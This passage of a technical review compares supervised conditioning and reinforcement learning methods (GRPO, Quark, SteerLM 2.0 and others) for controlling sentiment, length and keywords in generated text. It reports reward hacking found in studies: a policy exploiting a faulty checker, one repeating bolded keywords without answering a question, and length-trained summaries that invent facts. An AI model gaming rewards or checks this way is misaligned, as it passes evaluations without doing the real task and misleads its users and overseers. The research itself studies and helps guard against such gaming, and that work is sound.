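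Do and colleagues also checked whether the policy had merely learned to score well with the marker that supplied its reward. They trained two more markers that played no part in the reinforcement learning, one with a different architecture and one on different essays. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's agreement from 0.479 to 0.598 when measured with the first marker, and from 0.501 to 0.647 with the second. Most or all of the gain therefore remained, which is much stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than a score from the original marker.

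Even so, all three markers missed something. These are measurements of essays for which the requested overall mark was low:

| | Real essays | Supervised | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Depth of sentence structure | 5.34 | 8.09 | 5.48 |

GRPO brought the sentence structure much closer to that of real weak writers, but removed the few grammar errors that the supervised model still made. This suggests that a text can earn a low mark without reading like a struggling pupil's work. Do and colleagues did not have people judge the essays. Their GRPO models also started from the supervised ones and received extra training, so the experiment measures what reinforcement learning adds to supervised conditioning, not how well it works as a replacement for it.

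Żal and colleagues' German experiment had the same design and a similar result, though with one classifier as both reward and judge.

Supervised methods can also benefit from being graded by the same scorer that labeled their training data. *SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) trains models to rewrite one sentence of a story or review to match a requested sentiment from −1 to 1. VADER, a fast rule-based sentiment scorer, supplies the training labels and grades the output. On stories, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned with written instructions produced sentences in the right broad category (positive, neutral or negative) 49% of the time. With a sentiment label before every sentence, it reached 75%. The SENSESHIFT model, with only 395 million parameters, reached 78%.

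Eight people then compared SENSESHIFT with the labelled Gemma model. The result was close to a tie, as they preferred SENSESHIFT's sentiment in 31.0% of cases and Gemma's in 28.3%, and accepted both or neither in the rest. A prompted model with 120 billion parameters reached 66% on stories, but it had not been given VADER's labels, so it had no way to learn what kind of text VADER scores at 0.4. Masoudian and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

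Other recent results are harder to use for this comparison. *AFDBench* (2026) trained a model to write like the forecasters of the US National Weather Service, and GRPO raised its style score from 0.318 to 0.619. Supervised fine-tuning left the score at exactly 0.318, because one pass over the data at low numerical precision had barely changed the model. Liu and colleagues started their four author models from a supervised model that had already been trained to imitate the target books, but did not publish that model's style scores, so the reported gains could come from either stage.

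### What a fair comparison needs

The judge has to be independent of the reward. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. For sentiment, the judge should be trained on different texts labelled by different annotators, because a second classifier trained on the same film reviews is not independent enough. The judge should also be independent of the classifier that labels the supervised training data. Several judges are better than one if the researchers publish each judge's scores separately, since an average would have hidden the disagreement about GeDi.

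People should rate the outputs of both models without knowing which model wrote each one. They should assess sentiment, topic and fluency separately, because the students in the TOLE experiment saw the largest difference in topic. These new ratings can also show whether an automatic judge is equally accurate for both models.

A test of sentiment control must include some requests that conflict with the input. Prompt tuning looked acceptable on neutral openings, where 78% of continuations were positive, but poor on negative ones, where only 41% were. FAST's mismatched headline requests revealed the same weakness in length control. The test should also include requests for both positive and negative texts from the same model, because a policy that always produces positive text would look excellent on positive requests alone.

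A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting model, number of trainable parameters and labelled texts, with a similar amount of computing and similar effort in choosing the settings. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) shows how such a test could work on problems with checkable answers. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is supervised training on a model's own answers that pass a check, and used the same prompts and checker for both.

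GRPO solved 77.8% of the test problems on one set of prompts, and rejection sampling solved 66.9%. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on each set of prompts, whether or not it had generated more answers. A model trained with a reward for correct formatting alone solved 63.7%, so much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may be better formatting. A sentiment experiment could include a similar control, such as a reward for exclamation marks, to measure how much a superficial feature can raise the score.

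Finally, each method needs testing at several strengths. Li and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made TOLE's texts more fluent but their sentiment less accurate. If one method scores higher on sentiment and the other on fluency, the methods may differ only in how their settings trade one for the other. Researchers can test this by plotting sentiment against quality for a range of settings, as Korbak and colleagues did with toxicity and general ability, and checking whether one method controls sentiment better at the same level of quality.

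## Which approach controls length and keywords better?

In the most direct comparison, which trained the same models both ways, reinforcement learning controlled length far better than supervised training. However, supervised conditioning has worked well on short texts and on texts the model wrote itself, so the training data probably explains the gap as much as the method does. For keywords, a supervised system can guarantee that all the requested words appear by building the sentence around them. There is better evidence for reinforcement learning when keywords are one instruction among several.

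When a word counter computes the reward, the policy has no classifier errors to exploit. It gets the full reward for a 100-word request only by writing 100 words. But the counter measures only length, so the policy can still raise its reward while the text gets worse.

### Five versions of the same model

Zhang and colleagues designed LARFT for requests from 10 to 4,000 words. It uses GRPO with the reward from the earlier example, 1 minus the relative deviation from the target, and adds a second task. After the policy has written a text, the training program shows it the text again and asks how many words it contains. The counter supplies the right answer, so this part is supervised training:

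L = L(GRPO) + λ × L(counting)

The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls to zero by the end of training. A GRPO update changes the probability of every word in a text, so it mixes training on length with training on content. The counting task trains only on length, and it can still use a text that missed its target, because the text is a correct example of its own word count.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on 8,732 requests, three quarters of them for more than 100 words. They compared LARFT with no training, supervised training, GRPO alone, and supervised training followed by GRPO. These are the scores on LIFEBench, a test of length requests, where higher is better:

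| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04 | 53.84 | 40.93 | 43.93 |
| Supervised | 26.93 | 30.05 | 29.01 | 42.64 |
| GRPO | 54.10 | 70.94 | 64.02 | 67.39 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 52.23 | 65.15 | 66.48 | 65.14 |
| LARFT | 66.40 | 80.57 | 69.84 | 77.52 |

Nearly all the scores Zhang and colleagues published equal 100 × exp(−2d), where d is the average relative deviation from the target, although they describe the score as the percentage of answers within an acceptable distance of the target. The deviations are easier to interpret than the scores. Qwen2.5-7B missed the requested length by 31% on average before training, 60% after supervised training, 17% after GRPO and 11% after LARFT.

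When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only on the counting task, the models' scores barely changed (from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama 3.2 3B). Applying GRPO after the counting training gave scores 3.93 points higher on average than applying it without that training, and LARFT added another 2.95 by training both skills together. The schedule for λ also mattered. With a constant weight, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.44, only 2.5 points above plain GRPO.

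Better length control came at a cost, which was largest for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Quality of long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.85 | 82.49 | 62.90 |
| Supervised | 76.27 | 84.00 | 64.84 |
| GRPO | 73.38 | 74.15 | 58.88 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 64.75 | 77.48 | 63.43 |
| LARFT | 81.35 | 74.52 | 62.41 |

The fall in the IFEval score is surprising because IFEval includes length requests. The policy trained only to match exact word counts evidently got worse at other instructions. LARFT prevented about two thirds of that loss, but not the loss in mathematics. The Qwen models declined much less. Under GRPO, the IFEval score fell by less than a point for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose by one point for the smaller one.

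### Why did supervised training fail?

False labels are an unlikely explanation. According to LARFT's appendix, another model, DeepSeek-R1, had already written the answers used as training texts. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each prompt to request the answer's actual length. This is the same supervised conditioning that LingGen uses, except that the value is stated in words.

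Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, also relabelled texts with their own lengths, and supervised training helped. They gave a model 10,240 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that need answers of a paragraph or more, and requested a random length for each answer. The model often missed the requested length, so they replaced it with the answer's actual length, give or take up to five words, and trained the model on the result. They did not filter the answers for quality.

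| | LingGen | Xiao and colleagues | LARFT's supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of texts | Up to 100 tokens | Mostly 100 to 400 words | 10 to 4,000 words |
| Number of training texts | 6.8 million | 10,240 | 8,732 |
| Who wrote them | Outside writers | The model itself | DeepSeek-R1 |
| How the model receives the target | As a vector | As a number in the prompt | As a number in the prompt |
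| Average miss without training | 14.08 words | 46.09 words | 24.01 words |
| Average miss with training | 1.76 words | 27.68 words | 47.77 words |

The middle column shows errors for Qwen3-8B, and the last column shows errors for Qwen2.5-7B on a separate test of short texts. Because the tests differ, only the direction of change is comparable between the two columns.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised training failed because the model saw only correct examples and so never learned where compliance ends. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues also trained only on correct examples, as did LingGen. The small dataset and the number in the prompt can't fully explain it either, since Xiao and colleagues had both. Only about 3,400 of their examples concerned words, because they chose at random whether each request was for tokens, words or sentences.

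Zhang and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that long texts may have dominated the training because they contain most of the tokens. If every text were as long as the midpoint of its length range, texts of up to 100 words would make up a quarter of the dataset but only 2% of its words, while texts of more than 1,000 words would supply 55%. The results fit this explanation. Supervised training improved length control for all four models on a benchmark of long texts but made it worse on short ones, where the average miss rose by more than 15 words.

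A model also learns less about length from each token of a long text. The requested length matters most for predicting the end marker, which appears only once per text. The end marker is one token in seven or eight in a six-word sentence, but one in more than a thousand in a 1,000-word answer. LingGen's training data contained nearly 800 times as many end markers as LARFT's.

The source of the training texts may matter just as much. Both studies trained Llama 3.1 8B. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on the model's own answers reduced its average miss from 39.58 to 29.24 words, and Ruler, a supervised method that marks length with special tokens, reduced it to 27.31. In LARFT's experiment, supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's answers raised the average miss from 12.74 to 54.40 words, and Ruler raised it to 73.8.

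LARFT's supervised baseline also used a learning rate ten times as high and made three passes through the data instead of one. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings can remove much of the damage from supervised training, so LARFT's baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be.

In LARFT's main comparison, GRPO learned from the policy's own texts, while the supervised model learned from another model's. The gap between 70.94 and 30.05 therefore combines the effects of the training method and the data. To separate these effects, LARFT would also need to test supervised training on the policy's own texts, relabelled with their lengths, across the full range from 10 to 4,000 words. Zhang and colleagues considered relabelling the requests this way but rejected the idea without testing it, arguing that length and content would still be mixed.

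### Keeping count outside the model

Xiao and colleagues found that models can estimate the length of a short text they have written but become less accurate as it grows. Their main proposal, rather than supervised training, is to interrupt the model at the end of each sentence and insert the number of words so far. The prompt explains what the number means, and the model continues writing with the count in its context.

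These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the ELI5 questions when it was asked for a given number of words. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rated the quality of the answers out of 10.

| | Average miss in words | Answers within 10 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 46.09 | 14.7% | 8.06 |
| Running count | 20.86 | 56.3% | 7.50 |
| Supervised training | 27.68 | 24.9% | 8.08 |
| Supervised training and running count | 14.10 | 53.9% | 8.07 |

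The running count improved accuracy more than supervised training did, but it lowered quality when the model had not been trained with it. Xiao and colleagues observed that the model sometimes wrote to the target length regardless of what the answer needed. Training on texts with the counts already inserted restored the quality and reached accuracy similar to that of ordinary supervised training in at most a quarter of the steps.

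Supervised training made control over sentence counts worse. Qwen3-8B wrote exactly the requested number of sentences 48.7% of the time before training and 19.2% after it. Interrupting generation to insert a running count raised this to 91.2% without any training, since a model that can see the count doesn't need to learn to count from end markers. However, the interruptions slow generation because they disrupt servers that generate many texts at once.

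A model can also keep its own word count in the text it writes. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) asked models to draft a summary as a numbered list of words and then rewrite it as a paragraph. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this cut the average deviation from the target length to 8.8%, more than a third lower than with the best ordinary prompt. However, the two prompts that used this method helped only four of the six models, and all the summaries were of a single document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders. The method also makes the model write everything twice.

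Neither study includes a model trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much GRPO would help once the model has an accurate length count. Much of GRPO's advantage in LARFT may come from teaching the model to track length internally, which an external counter makes unnecessary.

### The shape of a length reward

Even with an exact counter, the developer must decide how much reward each length should earn. In a paper in the conference proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025), Fujikoshi and Okadome compared four ways of assigning this reward. They trained two models with about a billion parameters each to summarise news articles, mostly in 50 to 150 words. Each request asked for a summary of exactly, about, within or more than a given length, or between two lengths.

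- The binary reward is 1 if the summary meets the request and 0 otherwise.
- The plateau reward is 0 if the summary meets the request, and falls by 1 for each word outside the allowed range.
- The linear proximity reward also subtracts half a point per word when a summary meets a "within" or "more than" request but stays far from the stated limit. The first 10% is free.
- The exponential proximity reward follows the same idea, but the reward fades gradually from 1 towards 0, so a very bad miss costs little more than a bad one.

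For Llama 3.2 1B on English articles, the results were as follows:

| Reward | Requests met | Average distance outside the allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.1% | 21.2 words |
| Binary | 49.9% | 9.9 words |
| Plateau | 70.5% | 1.7 words |
| Linear proximity | 59.6% | 2.4 words |
| Exponential proximity | 61.2% | 2.1 words |

The binary reward did worst, probably because GRPO learns nothing from a group of summaries that all miss the target and so all receive a reward of 0. The binary reward did not help this model on Japanese articles.

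The plateau reward met the most requests, partly because it let summaries stay far from the requested limit. A 50-word summary satisfies "within 100 words", and aiming for 50 words is less likely to exceed the limit than aiming for 95. The published scores imply that summaries for "within" and "more than" requests went an average of about 18 words beyond the free 10%, compared with about one word under the exponential reward. Whether this counts as gaming the reward depends on what the user meant. Someone who has room for 100 words probably wants most of them used, but the rule doesn't require it.

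The second model, Gemma 3 1B, did not show the same trade-off. It did slightly better on both measures with the exponential reward than with the plateau reward, meeting 57.4% of requests compared with 57.1%. Fujikoshi and Okadome trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Length training also seems to have made some summaries less truthful. One article reported that four men had been convicted over a woman's death on a rafting trip and had ten days to appeal. The policy trained with the exponential reward summarized it in 56 words, within the 60-word limit, but invented an age for the woman and said that her family was appealing. Fujikoshi and Okadome noticed such errors while reading the summaries but did not count them. The two language models that rated the English summaries gave this policy only slightly lower marks than the untrained model, 17.2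 and 17.1 out of 20 compared with 17.8 and 17.2. Either serious fabrications were rare or the judges missed some.

### Length against correctness

In mathematics, answers, like length, can be checked exactly, so rewarding correct answers can keep length control from degrading the content. Aggarwal and Welleck rewarded their policy both for correct answers and for reasoning of the requested length. The resulting model solved about 1% fewer problems than a version of the same model trained without length targets.

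Its average length error was 3%, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this problem, was 18% on mathematical problems. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% and roughly halved the average error on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The stricter model did slightly worse at high token budgets, probably because it was less able to use extra tokens on hard problems.

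Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version for users who want to set a maximum length. Its reward is

R = correct × clip( α × (limit − length) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. Multiplying the two factors means that a short wrong answer earns nothing, so the policy can't profit from brevity alone. This version matched the accuracy of the model trained without length targets. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* describes using both rewards in turn, about 300 steps with exact targets and then about 100 with maximum ones.

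Careless length penalties can reduce accuracy much more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that when a penalty pushes a GRPO policy towards shorter answers, accuracy can collapse abruptly, often early in training. None of this work on reasoning includes a model trained on length labels, so it shows that reinforcement learning can control length with a small loss of accuracy, but not that supervised conditioning would fail.

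### Building a sentence around its keywords

A model that writes from left to right has to choose words that lead up to a keyword before it reaches it. Infilling avoids this by starting with the keywords and adding words around them. For example, given "harbour" and "frost", the model might first write "The harbour white frost" and then "The harbour was white with frost".

The training is supervised and needs no human labels. A program removes or replaces some of the words in an ordinary sentence, and the model learns to restore the original. In CBART, the system in *Parallel Refinements for Lexically Constrained Text Generation with BART* (2021), BART's encoder reads the unfinished sentence and predicts where words are missing or wrong. The decoder then fills in all those places at once, which makes CBART much faster than earlier systems that changed one word per step. The two steps repeat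 until nothing needs changing.

CBART keeps the keywords in place throughout, so it included 100% of them in Lorandi and Belz's tests. This guarantee comes from how CBART generates text, while training only determines how well the rest of the sentence fits. The method suits single sentences best. It has to use all the keywords in a fixed order and form, even if they don't belong together.

In reinforcement learning, the usual reward for keywords is coverage:

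R = number of requested keywords in the text / number of keywords requested

A coverage reward gives 0.75 to a text with three of four keywords. An all-or-nothing reward would give it 0, the same as a text with none, so coverage, like a graded length reward, helps the policy by rewarding partial success. Neither keyword reward guarantees that the words will appear, because training only makes the policy more likely to include them. Both also give the maximum score to a text that ends with a bare list of the keywords.

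None of the keyword studies directly compares a model trained on keyword labels with one trained on a coverage reward. Infilling is hard to improve on when the only goal is to include the keywords. The evidence on keywords within a longer set of instructions comes from reinforcement learning on mixed requests.

### Training on many rules at once

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on ordinary requests with up to six added rules, such as a minimum length, a list of keywords or a required format. A small program checked each rule, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results.

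The researchers tested the models on IFEval, whose 25 types of rule also appeared in training, and on their own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 other types. A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. Its score rose from 68.6% to 89.3% on IFEval's length rules and from 79.3% to 95.4% on the keyword rules.

The score on IFBench rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so some of the skill transferred, but unevenly. Scores on rules about word choice, such as using only words of certain lengths, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while scores on counting rules rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. The two sets of rules also overlap, so the IFBench rules are not entirely unseen. Both sets include a rule that puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and both ask for palindromes.

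The values used in training also mattered. For example, a policy that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than a policy trained on that lower range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. This resembles the gap problem in supervised conditioning, but with reinforcement learning the developer can close the gap by changing the requests, without finding new texts.

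Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same prompts and checking programs for both. DPO trains a model on pairs of existing texts to prefer the better one, which here met all the rules while the other broke at least one. Starting from the same Tülu model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar rules, GRPO's lead was much smaller, at 30.6% to 29.3%. DPO differs from supervised conditioning because it also learns from bad examples, and its texts came from five other models. Still, the result is a further sign that learning from the policy's own attempts helps with rules a program can check.

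### Meeting the rule and missing the point

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' test prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer must have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The trained policy never attempted the problem. It repeated those five keywords in bold over and over, which can satisfy every rule.

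The checks worked correctly here, but the reward contains no term for answering the question, so a better word counter would change nothing. In Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, by contrast, the classifier wrongly accepted invalid grids, and a better classifier would have helped.

Milder forms of the same trade-off were common. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of a chat model's answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also compared answers from before and after training without seeing the added rules, and rated the earlier ones higher.

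Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a general preference reward model, which scores how well an answer responds to the prompt. An answer that satisfied at least some of the rules gained 1 point if its preference score was above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. An answer that satisfied none of the rules got no bonus, so a high preference score could not make up for ignoring them.

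| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rules only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rules and preference score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The preference score restored most of the lost quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar rules. It also brings back a learned classifier, whose mistakes the policy could exploit.

The trade-off may not always be this steep. *VerIF* (2025) combines programs that check length and keywords with a language model that checks content and style. Including the language model's checks in training raised the policy's IFEval score from 74.7% to 84.5%, even though programs alone can grade that benchmark.

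## Can the two approaches be combined?

The two approaches can be combined because they differ in two independent choices. The first is whether the model learns from existing texts or from its own samples. The second is whether training uses a text's score as a condition, which the model reads before the text, or as a weight, which sets how strongly the model learns from the text. For example, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on its own samples, as reinforcement learning does, but uses the score as a condition, as supervised conditioning does.

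### Two choices, four kinds of method

If s is the score of a text y, the two kinds of update are

condition: ∇ log π(y | x, s)

weight: s × ∇ log π(y | x)

When a model is conditioned on the score, a bad text becomes a correct example of a low-scoring text. Weighting each text by its score instead makes the model learn less from a bad text, or learn to avoid it if the developer first subtracts a baseline from the score. Filtering is weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

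| Source of the texts | Score as a condition | Score as a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Existing texts | LingGen, SteerLM's training on labelled answers | Filtering, reward-weighted regression |
| The model's own samples | Quark, FAST, SteerLM's last step | PPO, GRPO, rejection-sampling fine-tuning |

A steerable policy such as L1 belongs in the same group as PPO and GRPO. Its prompt contains the requested length, but training still uses the score for matching that length as a weight.

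Most comparisons of supervised conditioning with reinforcement learning change both the source of the training texts and whether the feedback is used as a condition or a weight. Either change could explain why GRPO beat supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's answers in the LARFT experiment. Comparisons within one row of the table are more informative because the source of the texts stays the same. Korbak and colleagues found that conditions worked better than weights on existing texts. Quark and PPO allow a similar comparison on a model's own samples.

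### How Quark works

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue web texts with a requested sentiment, using 85,000 openings and a sentiment classifier. The method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a continuation for each opening, the classifier scores it, and the program stores it in a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal parts, or quantiles. Each part has its own reward token.
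3. The model trains by next-token prediction on texts from all five parts, with the matching reward token in front of each.
4. The model writes new continuations after the token for the top fifth. These join the pool, and the program sorts it again.

After training, the developer always puts the top token in front of the input. The loss for a text in part k is

L = −log π(y | x, rₖ) + β × Σ KL( ρ ‖ π )

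Here rₖ is the reward token, and the sum covers the model's predictions at every position in the text. This KL penalty runs in the opposite direction to PPO's, so it discourages the policy from dropping words that the reference model would use.

The labels are relative, so the top token means "among the best fifth so far", and the texts that receive it improve from round to round. The model therefore always has training examples for the top token, which it wouldn't have for a score that no text has reached. But the user can choose from only five levels, and can't ask for a sentiment of exactly 0.7.

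Quark controlled sentiment slightly better than PPO in all four combinations of opening and target, by 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points. The same classifier supplied the rewards and graded the results, but human raters also favoured Quark. When the target was positive, they found its text more positive than PPO's in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%, with no difference in the rest. When the target was negative, they favoured Quark by 37% to 21%. Both methods started from the same model and used the same reward, so conditioning on the score seems to work at least as well here as weighting updates by it. Quark also needs no value model or clipping. However, it keeps training on old samples, which PPO discards, so the methods differ in more than how they use the score.

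Lu and colleagues also tested parts of the method on a related task, avoiding toxic text. When the training data included all five fifths of the ranked texts, 3.5% of openings led to at least one toxic text among 25 continuations. Training on only the top fifth lowered this to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 79% to 43%. Keeping the worse texts, correctly labelled, evidently preserved fluency and variety.

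Another run trained on only the top fifth, without a reward token, and 14.6% of openings led to toxic text. The token's apparently large benefit is hard to interpret, because all text in the top fifth has the same token, which therefore carries no information. The runs with and without it should have given similar results, so something else probably differed between them.

### Which errors remain?

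Quark reduces exposure bias because the model trains on continuations of its own text. If a sample starts badly but recovers and scores well, it enters the top fifth, and the model learns the recovery as part of a good text. SteerLM's last step can also teach recovery, since it too labels whole samples by their final rating, but neither method identifies which words improved the text.

Sorting also reduces reward gaming, at least at first. In the earlier example, a classifier gave a score of 1.0 to one flawed text in a thousand and 0.9 to ordinary positive ones. Quark's top fifth would contain every flawed text, but they would make up only 0.5% of it, and training would not favor them over the other texts with the same token.

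Repeated rounds restore the advantage. If the model perfectly imitates the top fifth of the pool and adds a batch of the same size each round, flawed texts make up 13% of the top fifth when the pool holds five batches and all of it when the pool holds ten. A KL penalty or imperfect learning would slow this growth, but the calculation still shows why Quark needs an independent judge as much as PPO does. Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the classifier's biases.

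The last experiment in the Quark paper used a rule instead of a classifier to reward texts that repeated fewer word sequences. Raters scored the overall quality of texts from the smallest version of GPT-2. Ordinary training scored 1.96 and Quark scored 2.77. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, scored 3.00, and combining it with Quark scored 3.87. When a developer can identify which tokens are wrong, adding a direct loss on those tokens can improve on using only a reward for the whole text.

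### SteerLM 2.0: training towards a chosen distribution

The original SteerLM learns from labelled answers, but nothing in its loss checks whether a request for a rating of 4 produces an answer rated 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, added such a check and called the method SteerLM 2.0. The target is again the conditional distribution given by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, a) ∝ p(a | x, y) × p(y | x)

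An ordinary fine-tuned model gives p(y | x), the probability of the answer. A reward model predicts the answer's ratings, and a formula converts each prediction into a probability distribution over the possible ratings to give p(a | x, y).

To approach this target, the original SteerLM model, q, writes ten answers to a prompt with the requested ratings a. Each answer gets a weight

w = p(a | x, y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x, a)

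An answer has a high weight if it probably deserves the requested ratings and q writes it too rarely. The program scales the ten weights to add up to 1. It also computes a second set of shares, b, from π(y | x, a) / q(y | x, a), where π is the model in training. The update for each answer is then

(w − b) × ∇ log π(y | x, a)

At the start π equals q, so every b is 0.1. Training then makes an answer with a weight of 0.4 more probable and one with a weight of 0.02 less probable. The updates shrink to zero as b approaches w. Training therefore pushes the model to match the whole target distribution, unlike PPO with a weak penalty. According to NVIDIA's software guide, *SteerLM 2.0*, the training file stores the three log-probabilities behind each weight, so the developer can compute them all before training.

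SteerLM 2.0 trains the model on weighted samples of its own output, with the requested ratings in the prompt. This procedure resembles reinforcement learning, but the objective is closer to supervised conditioning because it minimises the forward KL divergence.

### SteerLM 2.0 against PPO and DPO

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, starting from the base model without Meta's chat training. Their reward model used the same base and was trained on about 20,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

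| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no labels | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9 | 39.1 |

MT-Bench tests conversations with several requirements, TruthfulQA tests factual answers to multiple-choice questions, and the other two compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. No method did best on all four tests. SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues also used that benchmark to choose which version of a model to keep. It beat the original SteerLM there by 0.11 points out of 10, and the two scored almost the same on the other tests. PPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but its lead over plain supervised training was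 smaller than the margin of error, and it lost four percentage points on TruthfulQA.

The training data also differed. PPO used prompts from HelpSteer2, while both versions of SteerLM used a separate collection of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations. PPO and DPO started from a model that had already trained on those conversations without labels. The table compares complete training recipes that share a base model and a reward model, so it can't isolate the effect of the loss.

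More importantly for attribute control, Wang and colleagues published scores for only one set of requested values: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. These scores show that SteerLM 2.0 can produce good answers, but not whether its answers follow a change in requested verbosity from 1 to 3 more accurately than before.

### Asking for a balance instead of a value

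A user may care about several attributes without knowing which values are achievable together. Some models therefore take weights as input, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. A weight sets how much an attribute matters rather than what value it should have, so doubling the weight on brevity doesn't correspond to any particular word count.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies supervised conditioning first to existing texts and then to the model's own. Reward models score every text in a dataset, and the model trains on the texts with their scores written into the prompts. It then writes 20,000 answers to prompts that request high scores. The reward models score these answers, and the method discards those that are mediocre on every reward. The model then trains on the remaining answers, with their measured scores in the prompts.

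A formula converts the user's weights into the scores requested in the prompt. With two rewards, the prompt requests the highest score in the training data for any reward with a weight of at least 0.5. For a reward with a lower weight w, it requests a score that is a fraction 2w of the way from the minimum to the maximum. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, it requests the maximum on the first reward and a score 40% of the way up on the second.

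Yang and colleagues compared this Rewards-in-Context model with five separate PPO policies, each trained for one pair of weights. All used Llama 2 7B. On four pairs of rewards for chat answers and summaries, Rewards-in-Context generally scored higher on one reward for the same score on the other. It took 153 GPU hours for two rounds of sampling and retraining, while the five policies took 1,477. A single PPO policy took about 295 GPU hours, nearly twice as many as Rewards-in-Context.

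The evidence for the saving is more convincing than the evidence for the advantage in quality. The reward models that labelled the training texts also graded the output, and no people rated it. For summaries, the PPO policies started from a supervised model that had become less faithful to the source text, and further training never fully restored that faithfulness. Rewards-in-Context started from the original model. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains its lead, so the result partly reflects the different starting points.

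### Putting the weights into the parameters

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Their method, CLP, keeps one set of parameters θᵢ for each reward and mixes them according to the user's weights:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₘθₘ

Each training step draws new reward weights w₁, …, wₘ, generates a text with the mixed parameters and rewards it with w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ, minus a KL penalty. The update then changes all the parameter sets together. In Rewarded Soups, an older method, developers train a separate policy for each reward and mix the policies' parameters only afterwards.

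A small example shows why joint training can matter. Suppose a model can write three texts, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two rewards. A policy trained on either reward alone never writes the third text, although it is the best choice when both rewards matter equally. Mixing the two policies' predictions can't produce it either, because both give it zero probability. In a test built on this example, Rewarded Soups also failed to find the third text, while CLP found it.

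The main experiments used news summaries and T5 models, mostly with 220 million parameters. One reward measured whether the article supported the summary and tended to favour short summaries. The other two measured overlap with a human summary and general quality, and favoured longer ones. In a test with all three rewards, policies trained separately on each reward did better than CLP when that reward had all the weight. At intermediate weights, CLP beat mixtures of those policies. The comparison did not include a separate policy trained for each intermediate balance, so it doesn't show how much quality a user loses by using one model.

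Writing the weights into the prompt needed fewer resources but gave less control. A 60-million-parameter model wrote almost the same summaries whatever the weights were, although a 770-million-parameter model responded to them much better. Mixing only the parameters of the attention layers worked nearly as well as mixing all the model's parameters and needed about a fifth of the extra memory.

### The condition and the reward must change together

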